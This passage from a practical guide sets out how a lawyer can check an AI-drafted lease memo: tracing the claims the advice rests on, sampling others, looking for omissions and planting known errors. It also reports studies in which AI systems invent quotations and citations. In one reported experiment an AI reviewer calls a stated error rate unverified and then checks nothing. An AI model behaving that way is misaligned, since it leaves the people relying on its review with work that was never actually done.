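| 5–20 | Marks the six claims on which the conclusion depends and traces each to its source | A wrong fact that would change the advice |
| 20–25 | Checks five of the other 34 claims, chosen at random | A draft with many errors |
| 25–30 | Compares the memo with her list of issues | Something the memo leaves out |

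Reading all 12 pages closely would take most of the half hour, so she starts with the conclusion, works back to the claims that support it and skims the rest. If the memo is going to the client, someone still has to read it through to check that it is clear.

Her first note might be "probably yes, if they give enough notice and owe no rent", followed by a list: notice, conditions, later changes to the lease, repairs, the deposit. Her answer may be wrong. Writing down a view first has had mixed results in trials, but she will also need the list for the last step.

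### Tracing the six claims

To choose the six claims, she asks of each one whether the advice would change if it were wrong. A wrong date for the signing of the lease might be embarrassing but would probably change nothing. A wrong notice period could cost the company another year's rent. She ends up with these six:

- The lease lets the tenant leave early.
- The notice period is 60 days.
- The tenant must have paid all the rent.
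- The notice must go to a particular address.
- Nobody has changed the clause since the parties signed the lease.
- A court has held that late notice doesn't count.

Tracing a claim means reading the relevant passage in the source, not just confirming that the source exists. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described legal research tools that cited real cases for principles the cases did not contain.

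She has an average of two and a half minutes per claim. She can check the notice period by reading one clause, but to confirm that nobody has changed the lease she has to look through the later letters. She can save time by having the AI system quote the exact passage behind each claim, with a page number, and then searching the lease for those words. She has to search the lease itself because an AI system can invent a quotation, as Pinsent Masons found.

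Software that checks citations can help her decide what to open first. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors but scored only 55.0% on F1, a measure that also counts false alarms, which implies that only about two in five of its warnings were right. All five models struggled with the subtler errors, though newer models may do better.

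### What five spot checks can show

Suppose three of the other 34 claims are wrong. The lawyer checks five, so she misses all three errors only if they are all among the 29 claims she leaves unchecked. The chance of that is

(29 × 28 × 27) / (34 × 33 × 32) = 61%

She therefore has a 39% chance of finding at least one error, assuming she recognises a wrong claim when she checks it. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of checks and errors.

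| Claims checked | 1 of 34 wrong | 3 of 34 wrong | 10 of 34 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 39% | 85% |
| 10 | 29% | 66% | 99% |
| 21 | 62% | 95% | Over 99% |

Five checks will usually expose a very bad memo but are a poor way to remove a few errors from a fairly good one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three errors, she would have to check 21 claims, and she might still miss the other two. She therefore traces each of the six important claims instead of relying on a sample.

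If one of the five checked claims is wrong, the best simple estimate is that a fifth of the 29 unchecked claims, or about six, are wrong too. One error is weak evidence for any exact figure, but it is a good reason not to sign the memo after correcting only that claim.

Random choice makes the arithmetic valid, but a reviewer who knows where errors tend to occur may do better. In an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI model reviewed briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. With one look-up, it checked the line with the planted error about twice as often as chance would predict. It caught 32% of the errors with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

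In another part of the experiment, 16 wrong figures got through, all in reviews where the reviewer never looked at a line that would have exposed the mistake. In all 20 reviews where it did look at one, it corrected the figure. This suggests that the number of look-ups mattered more than how carefully the reviewer considered each one, though Lijo tested only one AI model and no people.

### Looking for what is missing

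The lawyer's list makes it easier to notice what the memo leaves out. She can check whether the memo covers repairs, then whether it covers the deposit, instead of asking whether anything is missing.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that restructuring the question this way partly helped AI systems check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. When asked to judge a note as a whole, the systems did not flag notes with a missing fact reliably more often than complete ones. When they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, one version flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones, while another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

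People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other planted errors, though they found only a quarter to a third of either kind. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

The AI systems had the most trouble with omissions where a fact was missing from its main place in the note but still mentioned elsewhere. The lease memo could have the same problem if its background section mentions that the rent must be paid up but its list of steps for the client doesn't. The lawyer should look for each issue in the part of the memo the client will act on.

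A second AI system can suggest issues she forgot to list, but it has similar blind spots. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. The best system also made about 51 comments per paper, and about seven of them matched planted errors. Some of the others may have been right, because the original papers had flaws too, but a reviewer would have to read every comment to find out.

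Some omissions are harmless. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit that found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes for the same cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item the AI had. The lawyer's list should therefore contain only issues whose absence would matter to the client.

### Send it back, decline it or sign it

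She should send the memo back if any of the six claims is wrong, if the sample turns up a real error or if an important issue is missing. Correcting only the wrong sentence is risky because a wrong notice period may also have affected the dates, the costs and the recommended steps. If a colleague used AI to produce the memo, she should return it to them. If she generated it herself, she can give the system the missing document and run it again. She then has to trace all six claims again, because the new version may have changed some that were right.

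She should decline to use the draft if she can't open the source for one of the six claims, or if a second version also fails. She should also decline if the conclusion depends on 20 claims and she has time to trace only six. Under the break-even rule, a large enough loss makes a full check worthwhile, and a lack of time doesn't change that. She can instead work from the lease herself or ask for more time.

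If she signs the memo, she should record:

- that AI drafted it, and from which documents
- which claims she traced, and to which sources
- how many others she sampled, and how many were wrong
- what she did not check, including the 29 remaining claims

The lawyer can write this record as she goes. It would show a second reviewer what still needs checking, which the senior associate at Pinsent Masons didn't know when she relied on the partner's approval. Over time, the records would also give the lawyer an estimate of how often the tool is wrong. If the lawyer samples five claims in each of 50 memos and finds five errors, about 2% of the sampled claims were wrong. Several bar associations direct lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations before using it for clients, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), and keeping these records is a practical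 way to learn about them.

A general statement that AI can make mistakes is no substitute for checking the draft. Lijo told the AI reviewer that the drafts had a 3% error rate, when the true rate was 30%. In one version, Lijo also told it to treat claims about the track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

### The same half hour with a junior's memo

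If a trainee had written the memo without AI, the lawyer would still write down the answer she expected and trace the six claims, because a trainee can also misread a notice clause and the client's loss would be the same.

She would instead choose the five claims from awkward passages and from topics on which he has made mistakes before. She would also ask him how he knows that nobody changed the lease, but would still open the later letters herself if the advice depended on them.

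She would also send the memo back with questions instead of corrections, so that he learns to find the notice clause himself. An AI system may make the same mistake in the next memo unless someone changes its instructions or the documents it works from. She can therefore reasonably spend time explaining a trainee's error that she would simply fix in an AI draft.

If he used AI, she should go back to a random sample, though she can still ask him questions.

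### Measuring a team's catch rate

A lawyer can't tell from her own reviews how many errors she misses. Her team can estimate this by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work she reviews. Software engineers have used this method since the 1970s. Radar operators worked with artificial targets even earlier, partly to keep them alert when real ones were rare.

Suppose the team plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch 14, a catch rate of 70%. With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If the team had planted 100 and caught 70, it would run from about 60% to 78%.

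The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found seven real errors in the same memos, then

real errors ≈ 7 / 0.70 = 10

so about three remain. At the ends of the confidence interval, the number remaining would be about one or about eight, and this range still leaves out the luck involved in finding seven.

The calculation also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they are often harder. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 AI models reviewed code for computer hardware and missed 28 of 504 real bugs that AI had written, but only 9 of 504 bugs planted in the same designs. This may be because the planted bugs changed a single visible symbol, while the real ones were part of code generated to look right.

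*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a larger gap in a system that answers questions from databases. Checks that relied on an AI model's judgement stopped 70% to 90% of the planted errors, but the system stopped only 43.7% of its own wrong answers. If the legal team caught only 45% of the real errors, the seven it found would mean there were about 16, with about nine still in the draft.

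The best errors to plant are therefore real ones that somebody later found in a draft. Litvak's first invented errors were so easy to spot that the AI systems caught nearly all of them, and he had to delete text as well as change it to make the test harder. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a useful test design, with planted errors of four types and three levels of severity, only a few in each copy of a paper, and a clean copy to count false alarms.

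A team should also plant errors rarely, since reviewers who see one every day may become unusually alert. Six lawyers who each review 30 memos a week will review 720 in four weeks, so 20 planted errors would appear in about one memo in 36. That is about three per lawyer, too few to rank individuals. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors so that none leaves the firm.

### What experienced users say they do

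In September 2026 Anthropic published a report based on interviews with 129 people who had registered for its courses on using AI. Of these, 51% described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test, another person or another AI. About a tenth of those who checked this way combined several methods.

Sixty-two people named a barrier to checking. The most common was lack of expertise in the subject, although Anthropic had expected it to be time pressure. Participants who answered the final survey were less confident about judging whether an answer was complete (3.5 out of 5) than about judging whether it was correct (3.7) or knowing when to check it (3.9).

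In half of the 18 substantial accounts of a missed error, the person said the experience had changed how they worked. Some now have Claude quote its source before it makes a recommendation, and others approve each stage of a long task instead of only the finished result. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 380 law students in India. Those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. But people who check more often are also more likely to discover invented citations, so the survey can't show that the experience made them more careful.

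The interviews are useful evidence of the methods people use, but weak evidence of how often professionals check. The participants had chosen to take a course, and about two-thirds of those surveyed used AI daily. Only 94 of the 129 completed the interview. The interviewer was an AI system based on Claude. Another model helped sort the answers, and people reviewed at least a tenth of each theme.

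All of the answers were self-reported, and people can misremember how carefully they checked, as airline pilots did. Chat records, such as those used in Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, avoid this problem but don't show checks made outside the chat.

The finding about time pressure is especially hard to apply to a busy law firm. The interviews were voluntary and unpaid, so people with 40 memos to approve by Friday were probably less likely to take part.

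### Work outside one's own field

Even so, the finding about expertise exposes a weakness in the half-hour review, because most of the review's steps depend on knowing the subject. Suppose the same lawyer receives an AI-written memo on how much tax the company will pay if it leaves the lease. She can open the tax rule the memo cites and confirm that the wording matches. But she may not know what answer to expect, which six claims matter most, or whether an exception in another rule changes the result, so she could confirm every citation and still sign bad advice.

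In the emergency department study, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false description, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One error and six physicians are far too few to establish a pattern, but the case shows that someone with access to all the right records may still miss an error.

More time would help the lawyer only if she used it to learn the subject. She would probably do better to ask a tax colleague, before either of them sees the memo, what answer to expect and which issues the memo should cover. This might take the colleague five minutes. The lawyer can then trace the claims herself and ask the colleague about anything that doesn't match. If the memo's conclusion depends on a judgement about tax law, the colleague should review that part and sign for it.

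If no such colleague is available, the lawyer can still use the memo to prepare questions for an outside specialist. She shouldn't send it to the client as advice, even if she has checked every citation.
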